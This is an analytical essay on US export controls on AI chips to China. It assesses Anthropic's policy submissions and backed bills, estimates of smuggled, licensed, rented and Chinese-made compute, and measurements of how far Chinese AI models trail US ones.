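| March 2025, to the White House | Restrict the H20; lower the 1,700-chip allowance; fund enforcement | No specific request | Anti-smuggling agreements with host countries | Restrict exports of some model weights |
| April 2025, on the Diffusion Rule | Keep the rule; lower the allowance | No specific request | Extend the agreements to remote use | Restrict exports of some model weights |
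| July 2025, on the AI Action Plan | Keep controls on the H20 | No specific request | No specific request | No specific request |
| December 2025, to the Senate | Keep H200-class chips out of China | Make allies' rules match; ban more tools and servicing | Stop remote access | Consider barring companies with headquarters in China |
| May 2026, *2028* paper | Stop smuggling | Close remaining gaps | Stop remote access | Outlaw distillation attacks |
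| November 2026, to Congress | Pass the AI OVERWATCH and Chip Security Acts | Pass the MATCH Act | Block remote access | Crack down on distillation |

The last column raises the question of open-weight models, since several of the best come from China. In July 2026, during a dispute over proposed US restrictions on Chinese AI, critics accused Anthropic of lobbying for a ban on open-weight models. Amodei denied this on 27 July, according to *Anthropic CEO denies seeking open-weights ban, outlines national security priorities* (Chen, 2026).

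None of the requests in the table would prohibit publishing a model, which is consistent with his denial, but they are not neutral. Chhabra proposed that the US and its allies develop a voluntary "trusted AI" standard, which he expected to make buyers in allied countries prefer US models. The *2028* paper warns that anyone can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model. A critic could fairly say that Anthropic wants Chinese open-weight models to lose customers.

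### The three bills of 2026

By mid-2026 Anthropic was backing specific legislation. In his June essay on AI policy, Amodei called two pending bills, MATCH and OVERWATCH, "a good first step". He wanted democracies to form a coalition whose members would share chips and chipmaking machines freely with one another and deny them to adversaries.

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) followed on 30 November. Most of it is about regulating US developers, including by limiting how quickly they may use their models to build new ones. He also asked Congress to pass both bills and a third, the Chip Security Act. The National quotes him as saying the US could have "the best of both worlds" if it combined domestic rules with strong export controls.

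The AI OVERWATCH Act would give Congress the kind of oversight of advanced chip exports that it has over arms sales. It responds to the administration's policy changes on the H20 and the H200, in which Congress had no say. Lawfare reports that the chair of a Republican-led committee was behind the bill and that the White House's AI adviser criticised it. The version lawmakers were circulating in November 2026 went further and would permanently ban the sale of the most advanced chips to China and remote access to them.

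The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, addresses chips that leave the US legally and then disappear. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* explains that exporters would have to equip advanced chips with security mechanisms, such as periodic location checks. A server can check location by timing a chip's reply to a signal, because the signal can't travel faster than light and a slow reply suggests that the chip is far away. Companies would also have to tell the government when they found that someone had diverted a chip, as a sponsor of the bill explained at a June 2025 hearing (U.S. Congress, 2025).

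The MATCH Act addresses Chhabra's request about chipmaking machines. The US would press its allies to adopt equivalent controls and, if they didn't, impose its own on foreign machines it claims jurisdiction over. The Senate version covers all deep-ultraviolet immersion lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon and are one step below ASML's best. It gives the US government 150 days to act and allows one extension of up to 90 days.

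These details come from an opponent of the bill, the pro-Trump commentator amuse, who argues in *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill* that the president already has enough power to pressure the Netherlands and would bargain better without a deadline. The Dutch prime minister and the European Union also object to the bill. Internet Governance Project's *Running a Race Looking Backwards* (2026) argues, more fundamentally, that each law of this kind strengthens China's resolve to make its own equipment.

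The Dutch objection is awkward for Amodei. He describes his coalition as voluntary, with every member keeping "full authority over its own affairs". The Netherlands is surely one of the first countries he would want in it, but under the MATCH Act, Washington would apply the US rules to the Dutch if they did not adopt them by a certain date. He could answer that the coalition is pointless if one member sells China the machines. That is probably true, and it means he is asking Washington to coerce allies as well as to deny China the machines.

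All three bills had a good chance of becoming law by the end of November, at least in part. Rocco writes in *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls*, a post from an advocacy group that supports the bills, that the Senate was planning to include them in the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. House leaders of both parties also favoured adding chip restrictions.

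Anthropic can't claim much of the credit for this. Lau and colleagues attribute the momentum largely to a scandal at Nvidia that began when the New York Times reported that US officials believed a woman close to Huang was a Chinese intelligence asset. The woman had been an executive at Megaspeed, a data-centre company suspected of helping China get restricted chips.

### "Dominance" and the durable lead

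In its official requests, Anthropic never uses Amodei's word "unipolar" and writes instead about American "dominance" and America's "compute advantage". An order that Trump signed in January 2025 had already made "America's global AI dominance" a goal of US policy, and companies often borrow the vocabulary of the officials they are trying to persuade. But in the export-control sections of its 2025 submissions, Anthropic also left out the assurances in Amodei's essay that the plan was not simply to crush adversaries and that everyone should share in the benefits.

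Anthropic also left out most of Amodei's doubts. His essay says there is "at least the possibility" that a temporary lead becomes durable. The March submission says export controls will let the US keep a "durable lead" but doesn't explain how. The April comment cites the essay but goes well beyond it, claiming that the first nation to develop powerful AI "will gain a decisive strategic advantage". The comment also says the benefits of the Diffusion Rule will "compound with time" because US chips keep getting better. Amodei's essay gives a different reason, which is that AI can build better AI.

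Chhabra instead told the senators that the US could build the best models and still lose a "durable strategic advantage" if its companies and armed forces were slow to use them. This is close to Jeffrey Ding's view that adoption matters more than invention, though Ding draws the opposite conclusion about export controls.

Anthropic first set out the essay's mechanism in full in the *2028* paper, published for a general audience. The paper argues that more chips let a company run more experiments and find better methods, and that models increasingly do some of this research themselves, so an advantage in chips becomes "a durable lead in AI itself". It also gives a more specific estimate of the lead, 12 to 24 months, and renews the offer of talks with China about safety. The 2025 submissions to officials included Anthropic's expectation of a lasting lead but omitted the argument for it and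 Amodei's admission that it might not last.

### Nvidia and the charge of self-interest

Chinese companies sell AI models that compete with Anthropic's, often for less, so anything that slows those companies down is good for Anthropic's business. *Anthropic Armageddon*, a 2026 Washington Examiner op-ed, accuses Amodei of using fear of AI to crush competitors, mainly through safety rules that a small start-up could not afford to follow. It separately argues that the chip controls haven't worked.

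Anthropic's own comment on the Diffusion Rule supports a better case that its position on chip policy is self-interested. In it, Anthropic says that US AI companies can't get enough chips and that demand will probably exceed supply for years. If Nvidia can't sell to China, some of its production may go to US buyers, including Anthropic. Amazon and Google, two of Anthropic's biggest investors, also make AI chips that compete with Nvidia's.

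Anthropic had written that smugglers hid processors in fake baby bumps and packed Nvidia's chips with live lobsters. An Nvidia spokesperson responded to CNBC on 1 May 2025 that US companies should concentrate on innovation instead of telling "tall tales", and that America could not win in AI by manipulating regulators.

Nvidia had a point about Anthropic's smuggling examples. The article Anthropic cited for the baby bump case is about some 200 Intel processors for desktop computers. Another case involved 53,000 chips worth $12 million, or about $226 each, when an H100 cost more than $23,000 by Anthropic's own figures. Neither case is much evidence of AI chip smuggling. The comment also cites a more serious case in Singapore, where prosecutors were investigating $390 million worth of servers, but including the weaker examples made a serious argument less convincing.

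Amodei answers the charge of manipulation by saying that Anthropic accepts the same restrictions on its own product. *Anthropic CEO sees 3 areas where policymakers can help with AI* quotes him as saying "It's not some attempt to manipulate and order the chip market," because Anthropic wants limits "at every layer" of the technology. The September 2025 ban on Chinese-owned customers supports him, since Anthropic gave up paying customers whom its US competitors could still serve. The ban also helped Anthropic by making it harder for Chinese companies to distil Claude. When Chhabra asked for the ban to cover the whole industry, he was asking the government to stop those competitors from serving the customers Anthropic had given up.

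In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei acknowledged that people accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", or bending the rules to suit itself. In November he wrote that the company had often given up revenue, or part of its lead over competitors, for the sake of its mission. Zvi Mowshowitz, who generally supports strict AI regulation, replied in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes makes near-term sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't.

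Nvidia's interest in avoiding a ban on its H20 chip is at least as clear, and easier to measure. According to press reports that Anthropic cited, Nvidia shipped about a million H20s to China in 2024, worth $12 billion. Chinese companies had ordered another $16 billion worth before the US government stepped in.

The two companies also do a lot of business together. In November 2025 Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of computing from Microsoft's cloud, to run on Nvidia chips. Two weeks later Chhabra asked the Senate to stop Nvidia from selling the H200 to China. A company that cared only about its next deal would probably have kept quiet, so this is decent evidence that Anthropic believes its argument. It is weaker evidence that commercial interest plays no part, because demand for Nvidia's chips exceeded supply and Nvidia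 was unlikely to turn away a large customer over its politics.

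## Whether export controls can keep advanced chips from China

Amodei's premise is that well-enforced controls are "the only thing that can prevent China from getting millions of chips". This implies both that China would get the chips without controls and that it would not get them if the US enforced its controls well. The first claim has held up. Washington agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell China the H200, which was no longer Nvidia's best chip, and by January Chinese customers had reportedly ordered more than two million, according to Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026). At the reported price of $27,000 each, two million H200s would cost $54 billion.

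The second claim is harder to test because its defenders can blame poor enforcement for every chip that reaches China. Whether it holds also depends on which chips are counted. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* estimated that by the end of 2025 China would have 4.6 million AI accelerators and the US 14.3 million. If all of these count, China had millions of chips before 2026, but many of them were H20s or other weak chips, and Amodei seems to mean the number of good chips that a single company needs to build powerful AI.

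Analysts compare different chips by converting them into "H100-equivalents", dividing each chip's speed at 8-bit arithmetic by that of the H100. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses this unit to add up all the computing power China had bought, smuggled, made or rented by about the end of 2025. The total is 2.8 million H100-equivalents, or 14% of the roughly 20 million that the leading chip designers had sold worldwide. A second ChinaTalk writer estimated how much computing power Chinese models need for training and serving customers, and got nearly the same number. Even so, ChinaTalk is confident only in the order of magnitude.

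| Route | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Position under US rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | Allowed at the time |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 | Illegal |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | Generally allowed until November 2026 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | Not a US export, but many contain parts that Huawei obtained illicitly |

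More than half of this compute came from legal purchases and rentals, and only 16% from smuggling, so perfect enforcement of the existing rules would have left China with most of it. Amodei's phrase "well-enforced" therefore has to include writing stricter rules as well as catching people who break them. That is a fair reading, because he also writes about closing loopholes.

### Licensed sales

China legally bought nearly two million AI chips between 2020 and 2025, about three quarters of them H20s. Because the H20 is slow at arithmetic, those 1.5 million chips amount to only 224,000 H100-equivalents. That figure understates their value, since according to ChinaTalk an H20 may be better than an H100 at running a trained model.

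Another third of the legal total consists of A800s and H800s, which China bought in the year before the US closed the loophole in the 2022 rule. The Commerce Department realised its mistake within a month, according to RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), but did not correct it until October 2023.

H200 sales would have been much larger. The H200 has the same processing power as the H100, so each one counts as one H100. A January 2026 rule capped exports to China at half the number of the same chips shipped to US customers. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, calculates that this would allow between 787,000 and one million H200s. By 11 May, the Commerce Department had granted licences for nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips, which would have roughly tripled China's legal purchases. According to Lau and colleagues, Tencent's licence covered 150,000 chips and Alibaba's 75,000,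 and the Pentagon now lists both firms as Chinese military companies.

No chips had shipped under these licences by 11 May. Nvidia's later statement that it had halted H200 shipments suggests some chips may have shipped over the summer, but Lau and colleagues give no figure.

Much of the delay came from Beijing. Nvidia stopped making H200s for China in early March while it waited for Chinese import approvals, and Chinese customs held up chips at the border. Chinese companies still wanted the chips. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies reportedly considering sourcing H200 chips from the black market* put the black-market price of a server with eight H200s at about $330,000, 50% above Nvidia's price for China.

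For part of 2026, Chinese policy kept H200s out of China after the US had agreed to sell them, so Amodei's "only thing" is too strong for that year. This gives opponents of the controls little help, though, because Beijing can let the chips in whenever it likes. Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy at Biden's National Security Council and is now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks China's earlier refusal of the H20 was almost certainly a negotiating tactic to get better chips.

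The sales would also have left less computing power for US customers, because H200s use the same type of memory as Nvidia's newer B200s, and there isn't enough of it. The Institute for Progress estimates that making 100,000 H200s for China could delay about 75,000 B200s, so US customers would lose 1.7 units of computing power for each unit China gained.

### Smuggling and the $10 billion test

Amodei claimed in 2025 that a buyer can hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $10 billion, and there is now enough evidence to check this. He also thought a million chips might be physically difficult to smuggle.

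The largest indictment so far concerns Supermicro, a US company that builds servers. Prosecutors accuse a co-founder and two others of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers through a front company that was sending them on to China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that the servers held about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100-equivalents. The indictment explicitly says only that $510 million worth reached China, in April and May 2025, but it also alleges that most of the servers the front company ordered ended up there.

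The evidence is less clear for Megaspeed, the Singaporean data-centre company in the Nvidia scandal. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, and Nvidia could account for about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites. The remaining 50,000 would be worth about $1.7 billion. Nobody has proved that they went to China, and Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none did.

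Officials were slow to act on Megaspeed. The New York Times reported that Commerce Department agents investigated it for months, until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them and the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025. The Commerce Department says it followed proper procedure. It put Megaspeed and six other South-East Asian companies on the Entity List on 23 November 2026, after the scandal had broken.

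Epoch estimated the size of the whole smuggling trade in two ways, one based on chips leaving the legal supply chain and the other on sales in China. For the first, it added up the chips in indictments and press investigations, discounted the unproven allegations, and assumed that about a quarter of the trade comes to light, which gave 530,000 H100-equivalents. For the second, it multiplied the number of black-market dealers by the number of chips each was likely to sell, which gave 700,000. Epoch's combined estimate is 660,000, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

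The weakest part of Epoch's estimate is its assumption about how much smuggling is detected. Epoch based this partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible.

In the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases, an H100-equivalent cost about $17,000. At that price, Epoch's central estimate comes to about $11 billion over two years, with a range of $5 billion to $27 billion. Amodei was therefore too optimistic about the trade as a whole. He was closer to right about individual operations, since both of the multi-billion-dollar ones were discovered, but only after the servers had left, too late for an indictment to recover them.

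His conclusion about numbers has held up better. Epoch's central estimate is 466,000 smuggled chips in two years, and only the top of its range exceeds a million. The central estimate is roughly as much computing power as xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had at the end of 2025. But xAI has its chips in a few enormous clusters, whereas many of the smuggled ones went to scattered buyers in batches of a few hundred, and Nvidia won't service them. Smuggling on this scale could supply one serious competitor if somebody managed to collect the chips in one place, but not a whole industry.

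### Rented chips and the November 2026 rule

Export controls on chips did not apply to Chinese companies that rented chips in other countries, because those companies did not import anything. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* describes how INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and health, used 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Jakarta. An Indonesian company operated them. Trump had said that Blackwells were not for sale to China, but the Wall Street Journal, which uncovered the deal, found it to be legal.

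ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.03 million H100-equivalents for this route is the least certain of the four. ChinaTalk listed the known data centres that serve Chinese companies, the largest of which is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, involving Oracle and ByteDance. It gave each a range of possible sizes and added a multiplier to account for undiscovered ones. The estimate amounts to 36% of China's compute, which is presumably the basis for the "two-fifths" that ChinaTalk quoted in November.

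Chinese companies can probably use these chips for large training runs, although ChinaTalk doubts it because of the delay in sending data between China and the data centre. Training needs fast links among the chips, which are in the same building, but the engineers can be anywhere. If the Financial Times is right that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models in South-East Asia, the delay hasn't prevented large training runs there.

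China's use of rented US cloud compute could also have grown a great deal. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 are available to rent.

The Commerce Department's interim rule of 16 November 2026 is the first serious attempt to close it. The rule is 132 pages long, and McGuire explained its three main parts to ChinaTalk:

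- Companies in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil now need a US licence to buy advanced AI chips. The four Asian countries had become a smuggling hub, and Brazil is building large data centres for ByteDance and others.
- A provider with a large stock of chips needs a licence to rent Chinese companies more than the equivalent of about 800 H100s, or 200 of the best Blackwells.
- Chinese companies need a licence to have chips made at TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, with 14-nanometre or more advanced processes, whether or not the chips are for AI. Some technical conditions apply.

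Under the rental limit, a Chinese company could still train a good 2024 model on rented chips without anyone needing a licence. DeepSeek trained V3 in about 57 days on 2,048 H800s, and the same run would take about 145 days on 800 H100s. But the limit is low by current standards, since a frontier model of 2026 takes tens of thousands of chips or more.

The rule doesn't apply inside the US, which McGuire calls a "huge loophole". He thinks the Commerce Department already has the power to extend the rule, and expects Chinese companies to move from Johor to data centres in northern Virginia until it does. US officials could at least monitor chips in Virginia more easily, and cut off access to them. He also expects smugglers to shift to countries outside the five. In response, he wants the US government to have some oversight of any purchase of AI chips worth hundreds of millions of dollars, anywhere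 in the world, which would bring back part of the Diffusion Rule.

Early reactions in China suggest that the rule matters. Bob Chen, a venture capitalist in Shanghai, told AFP that the rule and the US companies' measures against distillation together amounted to a "total lockdown" in the short term, according to The Korea Times. His post about the "darkest hour" of China's AI models circulated widely before it was taken down.

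Supporters of the controls want Congress to put the restrictions into law because an administration can withdraw its own interim rules. The restrictions would go into the annual defence bill, whose chip provisions were still unsettled on 1 December 2026. Lawmakers were drawing on the three bills that Anthropic backed and a fourth, the BLADE Act.

The OVERWATCH draft would permanently ban the sale of "the most advanced" chips, but this would end the H200 licences only if Congress sets the limit low enough to include that 2024 chip. The proposed ban on remote access would need to cover data centres in the US to close the Virginia loophole.

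### Chips made in China

If the US closed the other three routes, China would depend on its own chips. Anthropic's *2028* paper puts Huawei's output at 4% of Nvidia's in total computing power in 2026 and 2% in 2027. McGuire gave the same figures in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which he wrote in December 2025 to argue against the H200 sales.

McGuire multiplied the number of chips each company would make by their performance, using the companies' published plans. He assumed Nvidia would make 6.75 million chips in 2026 and about 10 million in 2027. He considered two cases for Huawei. In the central case, Huawei makes one million chips in 2026 and two million in 2027, so their total computing performance is under 3% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 1% in 2027. The 4% and 2% that Anthropic quotes come from his high case, in which Huawei makes twice as many chips. Anthropic thus chose the figures less favourable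 to its argument, although it doesn't mention that there were others.

In a later study, Epoch AI reached almost the same percentage for 2026 by a different method. It estimated that Huawei could get enough memory for 1.5 million chips. Those chips would equal 880,000 H100s, compared with 23 million for Nvidia. That is 3.8% of Nvidia's total, and Epoch doesn't think the figure could exceed 6%. Epoch's number of chips is halfway between McGuire's two cases, so his central case was probably too pessimistic about Huawei.

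Some estimates are higher still. A report described by The Wire China forecasts that Huawei will make several million of its less advanced 910B chips in 2027. But even if Huawei made twice as many chips in 2026 as Epoch estimates, its output would be less than 8% of Nvidia's.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply it with data. China makes very little of it, and the US restricted exports of it in December 2024. About a third of the chips that Epoch expects from Huawei in 2026 use foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled, and half use slower Chinese memory. If Huawei had only Chinese HBM, its output could stay at about 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

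Some of the silicon in Huawei's processors also comes from Taiwan. TSMC illicitly made nearly three million processor dies (the pieces of silicon that do the calculating) for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, according to McGuire. ChinaTalk counts 1.25 million Ascend 910B and 910C chips in China. Even if each chip had two dies, they would need only 2.5 million, so TSMC could in principle have made the dies for all of them. McGuire thinks this may be close to the truth.

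This was probably a bigger breach of the controls than all the smuggling of Nvidia chips, and it means that China's apparent success in making its own chips came partly from evading the rules. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, relies much more on SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, and is less powerful than the 910C, probably in part because SMIC has trouble making large dies without defects.

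The comparison between Huawei and Nvidia has limits. It covers only one year's production, although chips stay useful for several years. It leaves out Google's and Amazon's chips on the US side and other Chinese designers' chips, which account for about a fifth of ChinaTalk's Chinese-made total. It also uses specifications on paper, which overstate how well Huawei's chips perform. DeepSeek's researchers found that a 910C performed only 60% as well as an H100.

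Anthropic's paper also cites "one study" as finding that the US will have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI companies if Washington tightens its restrictions. The paper doesn't name the study or explain its assumptions, and the best-known published estimates are different. Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) put the US advantage in chips made in 2026 at 21 to 49 times, assuming no exports to China and no smuggling. Unrestricted H200 sales would cut it to between 1.2 and 6.7 times, depending on how many China bought and how US companies used their newer chips.

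The figure of 11 is still plausible for total stocks. About three quarters of the world's AI compute is in the US, or 15 million of 20 million H100-equivalents. China has 2.8 million, which gives the US an advantage of a little over 5 to 1. Without smuggled and rented chips, China would have had about 1.36 million, and the advantage would have been 11 to 1. The study may not have calculated it this way, but the result suggests that tighter controls could roughly double the US advantage in compute and still leave China with more than a million H100-equivalents.

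### Whether the controls speed China up

The most common objection to the controls is that they make China better at doing without US chips. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that controls alone will largely fail to slow Chinese AI, partly for reasons other than smuggling. Jeffrey Ding worries that they speed up the growth of an independent Chinese industry that the US could no longer restrict.

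The market figures seem to support this. Analysts at Bernstein, an investment research firm, expect Chinese suppliers' share of the country's AI chip market to rise from 17% in 2023 to 55% in 2027, according to Forkast. They expect Nvidia's share to fall from 66% in 2024 to about 8% in the coming years, Tom's Hardware reports in *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. Jensen Huang said in May 2026 that Nvidia had "largely conceded" the market to Huawei.

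But market share is a poor measure of progress here. Suppose Chinese companies make 100 chips and China imports another 200, which gives those companies a third of the market. If the US blocks 120 of the imports, their share rises to 56% even though they make no more chips than before, and the country has 40% fewer chips overall.

Customers' behaviour is better evidence. DeepSeek, which trained V3 on Nvidia's chips, is reportedly training its next main models on Huawei's, and Alibaba's chief executive says the company is training the next generation of its Qwen models on its own chips. Both companies' engineers will have to write software for these chips and find faults in them, which is how Nvidia's products became so good. Chen called the November restrictions "a huge boost" that made everyone more determined to switch.

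Anthropic replies that China was already seeking self-sufficiency before the controls. Beijing had launched its Made in China 2025 strategy and its national investment fund for chips years earlier. This is true of the government, but Alibaba and ByteDance kept buying from Nvidia for as long as they could. The controls gave them a commercial reason to do what Beijing wanted, so Anthropic has answered only part of the objection.

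Events since then support Anthropic more strongly. Beijing restricted imports of the H20 and the H200 when Washington offered them, though it should have welcomed both if US chips kept China dependent. The Institute for Progress had predicted in December 2025 that Beijing would protect demand for Chinese chips whatever the US did. It also argued that China's factories could not meet that demand, so US chips would add to China's supply without replacing Chinese ones.

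AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* argues that without controls on chipmaking machines, SMIC would have bought at least one of ASML's most advanced machines in 2019 and probably many more, and could have become the world's second-largest maker of advanced AI chips. This is speculative, but SMIC's difficulties with the Ascend 950 fit it well. Chip restrictions give Chinese companies a reason to buy from Huawei, but Huawei has fewer chips to sell them because of the restrictions on machines. The objection would be much stronger if the US restricted only chips.

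The other part of the objection is Brookings's suggestion that a chip shortage pushed DeepSeek's engineers to be more efficient. Amodei's essay denies that the controls were the main cause, arguing that DeepSeek's resources were not much smaller than those of its US rivals. But if DeepSeek wasn't short of chips, the controls hadn't yet done much. DeepSeek has since complained of a shortage, most recently in its December 2025 paper on V3.2.

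Anthropic's main answer is that better algorithms multiply what compute can do but can't replace it. If the US has five times as much compute as China and both use the same methods, the US has a fivefold advantage. If scarcity makes Chinese engineers twice as efficient, that advantage falls to 2.5 times. Once US companies copy the new methods, it returns to fivefold.

US companies have been able to copy DeepSeek's methods easily so far because DeepSeek publishes detailed papers about them. But Anthropic observes in its own paper that Chinese companies seem to be moving away from open source and keeping their best models to themselves. If they keep their methods secret too, US companies will have to rediscover those methods, and Chinese companies will benefit from the added efficiency for longer.

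## Whether a temporary lead could become a durable one

Amodei's fifth premise is that AI can help build better AI, so a country with a head start might keep it. The leader's research may get faster as its models take over more of the work. Whether its lead lasts depends on how that pace compares with how quickly followers copy what it finds.

### How far behind the Chinese models are

In January 2025, Amodei wrote that DeepSeek-V3 was close in performance to US models 7 to 10 months older, measured by training date. By release date, V3 was only about six months behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But Amodei also thought Sonnet was still "notably ahead" on many tests, so V3 hadn't fully caught up with that older model.

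In May 2026 Anthropic put US models "at least several months" ahead, without saying how the lead was measured. Epoch AI reported the same month that, since January, the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score per model.

Comparing open models with closed ones is close enough here to comparing Chinese models with US ones, although OpenAI publishes some open-weight models and Alibaba keeps some of its models closed. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, scored well above OpenAI's open-weight model and slightly above Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max.

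The size of the lead in months depends a lot on how one counts. Epoch gives Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, 151.6 points. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5 that November. K2.6 was five months behind if one counts from Gemini, the first of the two to outscore it, and more than eight months behind if one counts from GPT-5, which scored lower. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, recommends fitting smooth trend lines to both sides' models instead, since new models appear only every few weeks or months. Epoch's scores are also uncertain. Its range for K2.6, 148 to 159 points, is wider than the 8-point gap.

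The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government office that tests AI models, does use trend lines. It treats models as students and test questions as an exam, and estimates the ability θ of each model and the difficulty δ of each question together. The chance that a model solves a question is then

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

Using this method, CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, from April 2026, was about eight months behind the best US models. On CAISI's scale, V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a question that V4 has an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

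V4 looked only two months behind on the tests that DeepSeek itself reported. CAISI's figure is more trustworthy because CAISI chose its tests before seeing any results and keeps some of them secret. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post comparing public and private tests, also finds that public tests understate the gap, by almost a factor of two.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured only hacking ability. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) puts leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, a June 2026 model from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In a simulated attack on a company network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI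 warns against applying these figures to other abilities, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) supports that caution. It also puts the model four months behind on hacking, but six months behind overall.

Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on 16 July 2026, briefly seemed to make all these estimates obsolete. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, four times as many as V3, and it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding (building the visible part of a website). Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) said the US lead was "all but erased". On a broader index by the testing company Artificial Analysis, K3 lost to those two models but beat GPT-5.5, which was less than three months old. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that K3 had overturned the belief in a six-to-eight-month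 lag, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

A week later the British and American institutes published their joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which showed that the gap in hacking ability was still large. K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in the simulated network attack, against 28.5 for the best US models. On 41 tasks based on flaws in the Chrome browser, K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, while the best US models did so on an average of 20. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, guessed that K3 was about six months behind overall, and at least four. He pointed out that all its published scores came from running it at maximum effort, typically with many more tokens than Fable or Sol used in similar tests.

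Chinese state media prefer to measure the gap by performance. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3% in October, the lowest on record. A small percentage gap can hide a long lag if the tests are easy. In CAISI's results, V4 trailed GPT-5.5 by only 3 percentage points on one mathematics test (97% against 100%), but by 34 points on a secret test of software engineering (44% against 78%).

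Later figures suggest that the gap stopped shrinking after the summer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of six to seven months on hacking in October, and ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates the same lag overall. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* forecasts that the new limits on rented chips and better defences against distillation could widen it to nine months. Z.ai has reportedly already delayed releases for lack of chips. On Artificial Analysis's index, Claude Fable 5.2 now scores 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 47. Artificial Analysis had recently changed its tests in a way that lowered the Chinese models' scores, so some of this difference reflects the new tests rather than a wider gap in capability.

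| When | Source | What it compares | Chinese or open-weight lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Amodei | DeepSeek-V3 with US models, by training date | 7–10 months |
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro with US models in five fields | 8 months |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | Chinese with US models, no method given | "at least several months" |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Best open-weight with best closed models | 4 months |
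| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 with US models overall | 6 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Open-weight with closed models on hacking | 4–7 months |
| July 2026 | Mowshowitz | Kimi K3 with closed models overall | At least 4, probably 6 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 with closed models on hacking | 6–7 months |
| Late 2026 | ChinaTalk | Chinese with US models overall | 6–7 months |

A reasonable estimate of the US lead in overall AI ability in late 2026 is six to eight months, about the same as Amodei reported nearly two years earlier. If the lead had been reinforcing itself, it should have grown in that time.

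These figures compare only models that outsiders can test. A company may use a better model internally for months before releasing it, so the true gap between the companies could be wider.

### How followers catch up

Six months is a surprisingly small lag for an industry with so few chips. *China's AI runs on American chips*, from the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, puts the US advantage in compute at about 16 to 1, and the estimates in ChinaTalk imply a little over 5 to 1 at the end of 2025. Amodei's guess that training gets four times cheaper each year allows a rough conversion of these ratios into time. At that rate, if both countries had the same methods, a company with a fifth of the leader's compute would need about 14 months to reach the leader's present level, and one with a sixteenth would need two years.

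ChinaTalk also estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow the US closely. The two estimates agree partly by luck, since the fourfold rate is a guess and ChinaTalk's scenario also removes some of the shared methods. But both suggest that following the US closely shortens China's lag by at least half a year.

ChinaTalk describes Chinese AI companies as "drafting" behind US ones, the way a cyclist saves effort by riding close behind another who blocks the wind. Much of this is legal. Chinese engineers can read US papers and blog posts, and ideas spread at parties in San Francisco. Once a method is known to work, followers don't have to run all the experiments that failed. Chinese companies can also train on the same specialised datasets and practice tasks as US companies, and pay less for them.

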